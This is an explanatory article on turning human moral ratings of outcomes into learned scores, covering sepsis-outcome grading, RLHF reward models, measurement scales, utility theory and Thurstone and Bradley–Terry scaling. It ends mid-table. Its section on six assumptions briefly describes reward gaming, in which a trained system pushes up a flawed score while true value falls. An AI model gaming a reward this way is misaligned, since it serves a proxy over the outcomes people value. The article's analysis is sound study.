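# Learning graded moral evaluations of outcomes from human ratings

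## From human judgements to a score for outcomes

Learning graded moral evaluations means trying to turn human judgements of how good or bad outcomes are into a numerical score that a computer can work out even for outcomes nobody has judged. An outcome is a state of affairs that may result from an action, described apart from the action itself. A graded evaluation places it on a range from worse to better. Most people would say, for instance, that a patient who leaves hospital on dialysis has fared better than one who died and worse than one who went home well, and many would guess by how much. Health economists have long built such scores to value states of illness. AI developers also train systems to act so that a learned score goes up.

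### Grading the course of an illness

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, wanted to train a computer system to choose treatments for it, and for that they needed a definition of success. Survival alone was too coarse, since two survivors can leave hospital in very different condition. So they wrote a scale with five grades:

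- 1: death after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline
- 2: death after a long illness that resisted treatment
- 3: survival with severe, unresolved complications
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with little lasting harm

Three clinicians graded 150 discharge summaries, which are written accounts of a hospital stay. The full collection had tens of thousands of summaries, too many for three people to read, so a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them all. The clinicians' grades served as a check on the model's grades.

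The researchers then turned the grades into comparisons, treating the patient's course with the higher grade in each pair as the preferred one. They used many such pairs to train a neural network to score each four-hour step of a patient's treatment, based on the patient's condition and the drugs and fluids given. The records cover at most 72 hours around the diagnosis, so a patient's total is the sum of up to eighteen scores, and the network learned to give higher totals to patients with better grades. Finally, the researchers trained the treatment system, entirely on past records, to pick one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs at each step, favoring those that lead to a high total.

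A handful of clinical opinions about what counts as a good recovery has by this point become a target that a machine pursues.

### Ratings, comparisons and learned scores

A rating is a judgement that assigns a value to one item on its own. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, but not by how much. The survey behind *Willingness to pay for health gains*, a study of early warning systems for disease outbreaks, collected both. Respondents read descriptions of two states of health, placed each on a line from 0 (the worst health they could imagine) to 100 (the best), and then said which of the two was better.

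Developers of language models mostly ask raters which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer and didn't have to score it. This is much of the method's appeal, because scoring a single item takes more mental effort than choosing between two, and people differ in how they use the numbers.

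But a simple choice between two options doesn't show how large the difference is. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work in which raters marked their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one to strongly for the other, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training. Tan and colleagues kept more of this information by requiring a wider gap between two patients' learned totals when their grades were further apart.

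A learned scoring function is a formula, fitted to the cases people have judged, that gives a number to the rest. It need not involve AI. The EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, describes a person's state on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain. With three levels on each, there are 243 possible states. According to *An empirical evaluation of the SF-12, SF-6D, EQ-5D*, a survey of 3,337 people in Britain collected values for only 45 of them, by asking how many years of life in a given state people would trade for fewer years in full health. A statistical model was used to estimate values for the other 198. The resulting scores run from −0.59 to 1, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, so some states count as worse than being dead. A later version needs a model even more, because it has five levels per dimension and therefore 3,125 states, as *A head-to-head comparison of the EQ-5D-5L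 and 15D descriptive systems* notes.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Lambert explains them with a thermostat that periodically reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing on or off based on the reading. More generally, a policy is the behaviour of the system in training, written as a probability for each possible output. The reward is a number that follows each choice, say 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Training changes the policy to increase the reward.

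Anyone can write down a reward for a thermostat, but nobody has convincingly written one for outcomes such as "the patient recovered well" or "this was the least bad way for the crash to go". Developers instead train a reward model on human judgements. The model gives each output one number, which they use as the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to build one for language models, which is to take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number.

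Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call reward models "proxies of the desired objectives". The proxy is the score that training raises, and the true value is what the score is meant to measure, here the goodness of the outcome. With the thermostat, the two are nearly the same, and a second thermometer would settle any doubt. But the only way to check a score for the goodness of an outcome is with more human judgement, of the same kind that went into it.

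### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, joins these parts into a procedure with four steps.

The process begins by sampling several outputs from the system for the same situation. For example, a language model might write two answers to one question, or a driving system might try different manoeuvres in the same emergency. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built 200 scenarios in which a car cannot brake in time and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right, with different numbers of people in each path.

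Mbrice and colleagues recruited two raters from a college population, neither of whom had any formal exposure to the ethical theories under study. The raters chose the more ethically appropriate run from each pair.

The third step is to fit the reward model. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs that people preferred tend to get higher scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give a formal account in which the procedure assumes that a rater's desires fit some reward function and that the rater's answers come from that function plus random noise. They doubt that real people fit this description.

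Finally, the developers optimise the policy. They change it so that its outputs score higher on the reward model, but they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy they started with:

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Suppose a starting policy recommends plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time, and the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. With no penalty, the best policy always recommends B. With a penalty, we find the best policy by multiplying each plan's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The new policy then recommends B about 23% of the time at β = 1 and about 86% of the time at β = 0.25.

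The penalty is there because people judged samples from the starting policy, or from something close to it. The further the new policy moves from those samples, the less evidence supports the reward model's scores. Some systems don't use this penalty. Mbrice and colleagues instead limit the size of each policy update, and they combine the learned score (weight 0.7) with a hand-written safety score (weight 0.3). Developers often repeat the whole loop several times, with fresh judgements on the new policy's outputs.

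RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, it is now one of several components in the later training of language models. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly rely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer is correct. No program can check moral evaluations of outcomes in this way, so training on them still requires human judgements and a model of those judgements.

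People often judge something other than the outcome itself. Raters of chatbots judge text. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), people scored short descriptions of actions for morality, and the learning system received rewards based on those scores. Mbrice and colleagues' raters judged how the car behaved, with the casualties as one consideration. Even the sepsis scale mixes judgements of outcomes with judgements of conduct. Its first two grades both end in death, but the first ranks lower partly because better care might have prevented the death. Someone who thinks it wrong to swerve into one person to spare three may still agree that one death is a better outcome than three. If a question doesn't separate these two judgements, the score will mix them.

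### Six assumptions

Several premises must hold before we can say that a system trained this way pursues good outcomes. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list similar premises for RLHF as a whole. Their explicit assumptions include that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher score means better behaviour. They also list what they call presumptions, which are habits of practice that few people defend outright, such as treating pairwise preferences as an adequate basis for human values. The six assumptions below are narrower because they concern degrees of goodness in outcomes, and each depends on those before it.

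1. **Goodness comes in degrees.** Outcomes must at least have an order from worse to better, and for most purposes the distances between them must mean something too, which is a question about types of scale. If outcomes were only acceptable or unacceptable, or if many pairs could not be compared at all, a finely graded score would have nothing to measure.

2. **Human judgements reveal the degrees.** A rater who marks one outcome 80 and another 40 has to be responding to how good they are. If the marks depend instead on the wording, the order of the questions or the rater's mood, the model will learn those things, and no later step can take them out again.

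3. **A model can predict the judgements for new outcomes.** The EQ-5D survey covered 45 states out of 243, and the possible outcomes of real decisions are far too many to list. Without reliable prediction the score is a table of cases already judged, and a system in an unfamiliar situation has no guide.

4. **The reward model's number measures the same thing.** A model can pick the winner of nearly every comparison while its scores are worthless as amounts. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing. The differences themselves matter a great deal, because training works on averages of scores. In the example above with β = 1, raising plan B's score from 2 to 4 leaves the order of the plans untouched, yet it lifts B's share of the recommendations from 23% to 69%. If the gap does not reflect how much better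 B is, the policy shifts by the wrong amount.

5. **Different people's scores can be combined.** A developer usually fits one reward model to the answers of many raters. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which models people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, fits a separate model to each participant because moral judgements vary so much from person to person. A hospital still has only one kidney to give. If one person's 70 has no common measure with another's, the combined figure depends on how each happened to use the scale, and the system pursues a value that none of them holds.

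6. **The score stays accurate when a system is trained to raise it.** Optimisation is a search for whatever scores highest, and that includes outcomes which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. When the proxy rises while the true value stalls or falls, researchers speak of reward gaming. A score can pass every test on ordinary outcomes and still lead a trained system to bad ones.

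Not every use of a score needs all six. A hospital that wants to review last year's cases, worst first, needs only a reliable ranking, and it can tolerate some errors because a doctor reads each file. A health ministry that compares two treatments by their average EQ-5D scores also needs meaningful distances between scores and a defensible way to average over citizens. But its comparison doesn't involve searching thousands of possible outcomes for a flaw in the formula, as training a policy on the score does.

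## What it means for an outcome to be good or ideal to a degree

The first assumption is that goodness comes in degrees. How strong this claim is depends on what kind of scale the degrees form.

### Three kinds of scale

The usual account of measurement scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, and its members were still divided when they issued their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement comes in several forms, which differ in how much we can change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose.

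| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Example | What you can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | hardness of minerals | B is worse than A |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a above 0 | temperature in Celsius | the step from A to B is as big as the step from B to C |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a above 0 | length | B is twice as long as A |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The readings are evenly spaced on both scales. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale.

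The sepsis grades from 1 to 5 are ordinal. They rank outcomes, but nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival, is as big as the step from 4 to 5. EQ-5D scores must be on a ratio scale to make sense, because zero is death and a score of 0.5 means that two years in that state are worth one year in full health.

Choices under risk depend on more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose outcome A scores 0, B scores 40 and C scores 100, and someone must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble averages 50, so it beats B. If B scored 90 instead, the order would be the same, but B would beat the gamble. The changes that an interval scale permits never reverse a choice in this way. For example, doubling the original scores and adding 10 gives 10, 90 and 210, and the gamble's average of 110 still beats B's 90.

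Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. He didn't want to ban them, because they often give useful results in practice. Using them is easier to defend when a psychologist is summarising a questionnaire than when a developer is building a system that will search for whatever has the highest average.

### Good and ideal

An outcome's goodness is relative to other outcomes, and there can always be a better one, while its ideality is relative to the best or fully proper outcome. Ideality has its own literature in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

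Standard deontic logic has no degrees of ideality. It divides possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, into ideal ones and the rest. An act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world and permissible if it happens in at least one. This approach fails when somebody does wrong. For example, a nurse ought to give the right drug, and if she gives the wrong one, she ought to report it. But she never gives the wrong drug in the ideal worlds, so we can't use those worlds to work out that she should report it.

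Logicians responded by ranking the worlds. Among the worlds in which the nurse gives the wrong drug, those in which she reports it rank higher. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, describe such a ranking in terms of "different degrees of ideality". Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, define ideality as an ordering of worlds by how well each satisfies obligations or norms. In the earlier work they build on, a statement is obligatory if it holds in every maximally ideal alternative situation. They then drop the ranking because they want to write legal contracts that a computer can reason about, and for that it's enough to know what someone is obliged to do. In their example, an agent who unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again, but their account doesn't represent how bad it would be to leave it open.

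The opposite approach keeps the ranking and gives up the ideal worlds. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. This principle requires only a "better than" relation and no best outcome, though the paper leaves open which kind of preference relation works best.

### From ranked worlds to numbers

A ranking of worlds is still an ordinal scale, and a well-known puzzle shows its limits. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, but nobody knows which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If we block the shaft they are in, all ten live, and if we block the other, all ten die. If we block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner dies.

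Most people would leave both shafts open, but the linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account of "must" implies that we must block one. As Chung and Mascarenhas summarise it in *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, a "must" sentence is true if what it requires holds in all the best of the relevant worlds. In the best worlds all ten miners live, and in each of those worlds somebody blocked a shaft. Some later versions of Kratzer's theory avoid this implication by ranking the options by expected utility.

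Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gets the intuitive answer by giving each world a number, here the number of miners saved. The idea of attaching values to worlds goes back at least to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in 1967, according to *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014). The expected value of an action is then

sum over the worlds in which it happens of (value of the world × probability of the world, given the action)

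Blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5, and blocking neither has a value of 9. This choice has the same structure as the one between A, B and C with B at 90. What we ought to do depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, not just on their order. If the half-flooded shafts would drown six miners instead of one, the order would be the same, but leaving both open would save only 4, so blocking a shaft would be better.

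The numbers can be coarse. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, reads "you ought to do A if C" as meaning that, given C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. He scores worlds −1, 0 or +1 for "very undesirable", "bearable" and "very desirable". For example, rain without an umbrella gets −1. Each step stands for a huge difference in utility. He limits the analysis to prudence, excluding moral duties.

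The linguist Daniel Lassiter argues that this arithmetic is already present in ordinary language. His evidence is how people use "or". Rain or snow is at least as likely as rain alone, but "a free holiday or a broken leg" is worse than the holiday and better than the broken leg. *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* compares likelihood to weight and goodness to heat. Two buckets of water together weigh more than either, while their mixture has a temperature in between, as an average does. Lassiter therefore puts "good" on an interval scale and analyses it as expected value, as Bove (2018) explains in a review of his book *Graded Modality*. "Ought" and "should" use the same scale. In Chung and Mascarenhas's summary, "should" requires an expected value well above a threshold that the context sets. "Must" requires a very high threshold and also that every probable alternative be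 worse than indifferent.

Cariani (2014) objects that a theory of what words mean shouldn't contain a theory of how to decide. Suppose John believes that everyone ought to pick the option with the best possible result, however unlikely. In the miners puzzle, he would tell us to block a shaft. That is terrible advice, but John doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "ought". I doubt that usage could settle more than how speakers think about goodness. The way they combine "good" with "or" is evidence that they think of it as something like temperature, but it is no evidence of how far apart two outcomes really are.

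### When the scale has a top

Corfield notes in *Lassiter, Graded Modality* that scales can be open at both ends, closed only at the bottom, closed only at the top, or closed at both ends. A glass can be completely full because the scale for "full" has a maximum, and "ideal" is similar. "Good" resembles "tall", which has no maximum.

The top of an interval scale gives us a fixed point from which to measure how far outcomes fall short. If the ideal scores 100 and two outcomes score 90 and 80, their shortfalls are 10 and 20, so the second is twice as far from ideal as the first. If we double all three scores and add 10, they become 210, 190 and 170. The shortfalls are then 20 and 40, and the second is still twice the first. Shortfalls therefore form a ratio scale, even though the scores themselves don't.

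Someone has to decide where the top of the scale is. Chung and Mascarenhas point out that their summary of Kratzer relies on the Limit Assumption, which is that a set of best worlds exists. Such a set may not exist, because perhaps for every good world there is a better one with one more happy person in it. In a narrow setting, such as a patient's recovery, it is easier to agree on a top, but improvements beyond it then don't count. If the ideal is leaving hospital without lasting harm, the outcome is rated no higher when a patient leaves in better health than before the illness.

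A developer cannot safely convert an open-ended score into a bounded one, because the conversion can change which option has the higher average. If three outcomes score 0, 1 and 3, an even chance of the 0 or the 3 averages 1.5, which beats a certain 1. Replacing each score x with x/(1 + x), which keeps the order and never reaches 1, turns the scores into 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The gamble then averages 0.375, which is worse than the certain 0.5. A bound does limit how much a system can gain from any one error in the score, but the choice of curve is a substantive judgement about how much better some outcomes are than others.

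### The argument for a single number

Everything so far has taken the numbers for granted. The best argument that they exist is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe theorems of this kind as support for the common assumption that a utility or reward function can represent what people want. To apply the theorem to goodness, read "better" where the original has "preferred". The four premises, which the AI researcher Demski lists in their usual form, then become:

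1. Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some chance of C, with A otherwise, is exactly as good as B for certain.
4. Independence: if X is better than Y, then replacing Y with X in a larger gamble makes that gamble better, and replacing it with something equally good makes no difference.

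Suppose the worst outcome, A, scores 0 and the best, C, scores 100. Continuity implies that some gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B. If that gamble gives a 90% chance of C, B scores 90. Independence implies that we can replace B with this gamble wherever B is a prize in a larger gamble, without making the larger gamble better or worse. Replacing every outcome this way reduces any gamble to a single gamble between C and A, whose chance of C, as a percentage, equals the original gamble's average score. Since a higher chance of C is better, one gamble is better than another exactly when its average score is higher. The scores form an interval scale because only the values 0 and 100 were chosen freely.

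Transitivity is the premise that people question least, since without it a series of improvements could end at the outcome it started from. Continuity looks doubtful in extreme cases, because some people would say that relief from a headache is not worth even a tiny risk of death. The usual reply is that these same people accept such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller.

Independence is hard to reconcile with fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the outcome is equally good whoever gets it. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than just handing the kidney to one of them. Independence implies that the coin toss can't be better, because it only mixes two equally good outcomes. Defenders answer that "got the kidney in a fair draw" and "got it as a favour" are different outcomes. This preserves independence, but it makes the way the patient got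 the kidney part of the outcome, and a score for outcomes apart from actions was supposed to leave that out.

### Outcomes that are hard to compare

Completeness faces the most serious objection. Suppose an operation could leave a patient with fifteen more years of life but no speech, or with eight more years and speech intact, and neither outcome seems better. If the two were equally good, adding a week to the fifteen years would make that outcome better than the other. Yet the extra week doesn't seem to make it better. So neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good, which contradicts completeness. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

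The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In her view, things on a par can still be compared. For example, Mozart is a greater artist than a plainly bad painter. We can imagine improving the painter in tiny steps until we reach Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make the two artists impossible to compare, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

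Some critics think we don't know which outcome is better. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so some cases have no definite answer. Chang replies that we can stipulate whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald and lose nothing, but stipulating an answer in the patient's case would leave a real question unanswered. I think the vagueness view withstands this objection, because a vague word can matter a great deal when a life depends on it. But the view doesn't give raters a complete ranking of outcomes that they could use.

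A more modest defence treats completeness as something that could be added later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry reports that many people deny that rationality requires complete preferences, and that most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that we could complete them without breaking the other rules. But there may be many ways to complete them, each giving different numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with intervals or with several numbers at once. A model with a single output cannot do this. If it gives 70 to both endings of the operation and 70.1 to the version with the extra week, a system that maximises the score will always choose the extra week.

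### Whether utility measures goodness

Even if we grant all four premises, the number they yield might only describe a pattern of choices, not measure how good an outcome is. The economist John Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, by showing that under certain conditions overall good is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Amartya Sen called one of Harsanyi's results "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. According to this criticism, which John Weymark developed, Harsanyi's formula was right, but he had not shown that the utilities in it measured well-being.

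Suppose that in the example of A, B and C, B really has 40 units of goodness, with A at 0 and C at 100, but people prefer B to an even chance of A or C because they dislike risk. The theorem's method will give B a utility above 50, perhaps 90. This utility correctly describes their choices but overstates how good B is. We could describe the same choices by keeping B at 40 and assuming people follow a more cautious rule than taking the average. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) makes this criticism in terms of scales, arguing that the utility theory is ordinal while Harsanyi's conclusion needs meaningful distances between utilities.

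Broome responds by asking what the 40 could mean, since we have no instrument for measuring goodness. If we say that the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C, part of what we mean may be that B is better than an even chance of A or C. In that case utility is the measure of goodness, and B's true score is 90. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on similar grounds. She argues that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi went as far as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think it settles the normative question. Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without further examination, so its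 popularity is weak evidence either way.

I lean towards Broome and Greaves on the philosophy, but Sen's point matters in practice whoever is right. Training maximises an average, so it needs numbers that are right for gambles. A rater asked "how good is this, from 0 to 100?" may sincerely answer 40 and still prefer B to the gamble. Training on that 40 will produce a system that takes risks the rater would refuse.

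### Outcomes, acts and blame

A nurse gives a patient a routine drug, and the patient dies from a rare allergy that the nurse had no way of knowing about. Another nurse tries to poison a patient but picks up a harmless bottle by mistake, and the patient goes home well. The first outcome is far worse, but the second nurse did something far more wrong and deserves more blame.

Experiments find the same pattern. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews studies in which researchers varied an agent's intention and the result independently. People judged accidents less wrong and less blameworthy than failed attempts, even though only the accidents did harm. Malle sorts moral judgements into four classes:

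- Evaluations ("bad") can apply to anything, including an outcome that nobody intended.
- Norm judgements ("permissible", "forbidden") usually concern an intentional act that hasn't happened yet.
- Wrongness judgements concern an intentional act that someone has performed.
- Blame falls on a person, and takes in the outcome, the person's reasons and whether they could have prevented it.

Some moral judgments come in degrees more than others. In a billion words of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in graded phrases such as "how bad" or "pretty bad" than in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Blame is also graded, but a high blame score doesn't indicate how bad the outcome was.

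The wording of a question can therefore change the answers. In one study of a trolley dilemma, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a train to save many people, killing one. If "morally wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of another group should have called diverting it wrong, but 49% did. Other studies found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects this is because they asked about acts already done and used rating scales for every word. A developer collecting graded scores would probably ask in the same way. If a rating form gets the same number for all these questions, people might still distinguish between them when asked differently.

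### Judged goodness and goodness itself

Raters can be wrong even when the question about outcomes is clear and their answers are perfectly consistent. A panel of slave owners in 1800 could have satisfied all four premises of the theorem while giving the suffering of enslaved people no weight. A model that learned their scale exactly would have repeated their error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that expected utility theory is "silent on which preferences are normatively acceptable".

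What it means for a rating to be wrong depends on an old dispute in philosophy. *On Goodness* (2020) illustrates it with the sentence "Pleasure is good". Cognitivists think this sentence states something that people can believe and that is true or false, so a rating can be factually mistaken. Non-cognitivists deny this, and many hold that such sentences express attitudes. They can still criticise a rating, for instance because the rater didn't know that a patient was in constant pain, or would take the rating back after a night's sleep.

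On either view, researchers can check a learned score only against more human judgement. They can come closest to checking it against goodness itself by giving the same people more facts, more time and someone to argue with, then seeing whether their ratings change.

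## How comparisons and ratings are turned into a scale

A rater who calls one outcome worse than another gives the order of the two but not the distance between them. We can estimate that distance by asking many people and measuring how much they agree. Louis Thurstone did this for crimes in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), and developers who train reward models on comparisons still rely on the same idea.

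### Thurstone's scale of crimes

The psychologist Thurstone listed 19 offences ranging from vagrancy to homicide. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious crime in each of the 171 possible pairs. Students who thought two crimes equally serious had to guess. Thurstone was measuring how serious people judge crimes to be, and he granted that their judgement might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

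His starting point was simple. Suppose 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% say that B is worse than crime C. Then A and B seem to be further apart in seriousness than B and C. He turned this into numbers in four steps:

1. How serious a crime seems to a person varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone assumed that these perceived values follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, around an average. That average is the crime's scale value.
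2. Someone who compares two crimes picks the one that seems more serious at that moment. The perceived difference also follows a normal curve, centred on the difference between the two scale values.
3. The share of people who pick the first crime equals the part of this curve that lies above zero. A table of the normal curve converts the share into a distance, measured in standard deviations of the perceived difference. A share of 50% gives a distance of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 98% gives about 2. In Thurstone's data 75.4% of students called forgery more serious than bootlegging, which gives 0.69.
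4. If the standard deviation is the same for every pair, it can serve as the unit of the scale. A crime's scale value is then its average distance from all the crimes on the list.

These steps do not determine a zero point or a natural unit, so the result is at best an interval scale. Thurstone set the zero at vagrancy, the least serious offence on his scale, and deliberately left the numbers off his chart.

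To check the scale, he dropped the assumption that every crime's perceived seriousness varies equally and estimated a separate standard deviation for each crime. Seduction, then a crime in many American states, had a scale value of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438. Forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a standard deviation of 0.613. The scale values differ by 0.711, and the standard deviations combine to √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753. Dividing gives 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94, which under the normal curve predicts that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery. The actual share was 82%. Many other pairs fitted even better, though a few were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

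The check used the same answers that produced the scale, so it doesn't show that the scale would predict new answers. But 19 scale values and 19 standard deviations reproduced the shares for all 171 pairs fairly closely, which would be unlikely if the students had judged each pair by a different standard.

### One person or 266

The four steps describe one person who judges the same pair repeatedly. Thurstone had one judgement of each pair from each of 266 people, and he treated the judgements as if they all came from one person. He called this "a weak point in the argument".

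Suppose 60% of a group firmly believe that abortion is much worse than arson, and the other 40% just as firmly believe that arson is much worse. Thurstone's method would place the two acts only 0.25 apart, almost level. A short distance on a group's scale can therefore mean either that people find two things similar or that they disagree strongly about which is worse.

Rape came out at the top of the scale, even though 56% of the students had judged homicide to be worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone thought this might be due to chance. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale*, Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz (2022) found a reversal too large to be chance. They had 219 students in Poland compare ten offences, and 67% called paedophile acts worse than violent rape, but the scale placed rape very slightly higher.

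This happens because a crime's scale value averages over its comparisons with all the other crimes. Of the Polish students, 94% called rape worse than kidnapping for ransom, while only 83% called paedophile acts worse than kidnapping for ransom. The normal curve turns the gap between these two large majorities into a long distance on the scale. When each crime gets only one number, fitting some comparisons more closely means fitting others less closely.

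Seventy years after the original study, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs and definitions to 260 college students. The old and new scale values had a correlation of 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in one set unexplained by the other, though Stone calls the similarity remarkable. Homicide had replaced rape as the offense judged most serious. Seduction had dropped on the scale, as had bootlegging, which Thurstone's students judged during Prohibition. The method may have worked equally well both times, since a scale of judged seriousness should change when opinions change.

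### What an arbitrary zero rules out

Gorsuch (1938), in *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes*, wanted to score the records of repeat offenders. He sent Thurstone-style comparisons of 16 crimes to 158 professionals, including judges, clergymen and psychologists, and 80 returned them. Another 13 wrote to say why they wouldn't, many because they felt unable to compare crimes in the abstract.

Gorsuch assumed a zero point and then added up the scores of each prisoner's earlier crimes. A burglary (3.46) and a larceny, or simple theft (2.95), came to 6.41, which made them a worse record than one homicide (5.24). But this ranking depends on where the zero is. If we subtract 1.3 from every score, the lowest one, for drunkenness, is still just above zero. The burglary and larceny now total 3.81 and the homicide scores 3.94, so the homicide is the worse record. The 80 professionals' answers give no reason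 to prefer either zero.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Thurstone's method in 1952. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and a simpler formula:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the difference is 2. Since e^−2 is about 0.135, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 88%. Differences of 0, 1 and 4 give 50%, 73% and 98%. We can also calculate the difference from the share p of raters who prefer A, as ln(p / (1 − p)).

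The formula assumes that near-unanimity means a large difference. If 99% of people prefer A, the difference is 4.6. If 99.9% do, it is 6.9, and if everyone does, it has no finite value. This is a problem in the Polish data, where the share of students who thought murder worse than slander rounds to 100%.

Trivial but obvious improvements show what is wrong with the assumption. Imagine three floods:

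- A kills 90 people.
- B kills the same 90 people and also breaks one window.
- C kills 60 people and leaves 200 permanently disabled.

Nearly everyone will prefer A to B, so suppose 99% do. The choice between A and C is hard, so suppose 70% prefer A. The window makes no difference to that choice, so 70% also prefer B to C. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of answers about each pair, it puts A about 1.6 points above B and B only 0.17 above C. On this scale, one broken window counts about nine times as much as the difference between 90 deaths and 60 deaths with 200 disabilities.

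The error comes from the model's assumption about variation. A share of 99% means that a difference is large compared with how much people's perception of it varies. For A and B, that perception hardly varies, because any mood that makes one flood seem worse does the same to the other, so a tiny difference is enough to decide the choice. Thurstone's general theory has a term for this linked variation, but the simple version in common use sets it to zero, and the Bradley–Terry model makes a similar simplification.

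Comparing A and B with many other outcomes would bring their scores closer together, since the window wouldn't matter in any of those comparisons. Thurstone's design offers this protection because it compares every crime with every other, but the protection is much weaker when most comparisons pair nearly identical outcomes.

### Asking people for amounts

Researchers can ask people for distances directly instead of inferring them from disagreement. The usual methods are said to produce different types of scale, and each claim depends on an assumption about the respondents.

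| Method | What people do | Scale it claims to yield | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rating | put each item in a grade, say from 1 to 15 | interval | the steps between grades are equal |
| Magnitude estimation | give each item a number in proportion to its size | ratio | people can judge proportions and report them |
| Willingness to pay | name the most they would pay to avoid an outcome | ratio, in money | a dollar matters equally to everyone |
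| Standard gamble | name the risk of death they would accept to be cured | interval, or ratio if death is zero | people choose by expected utility |
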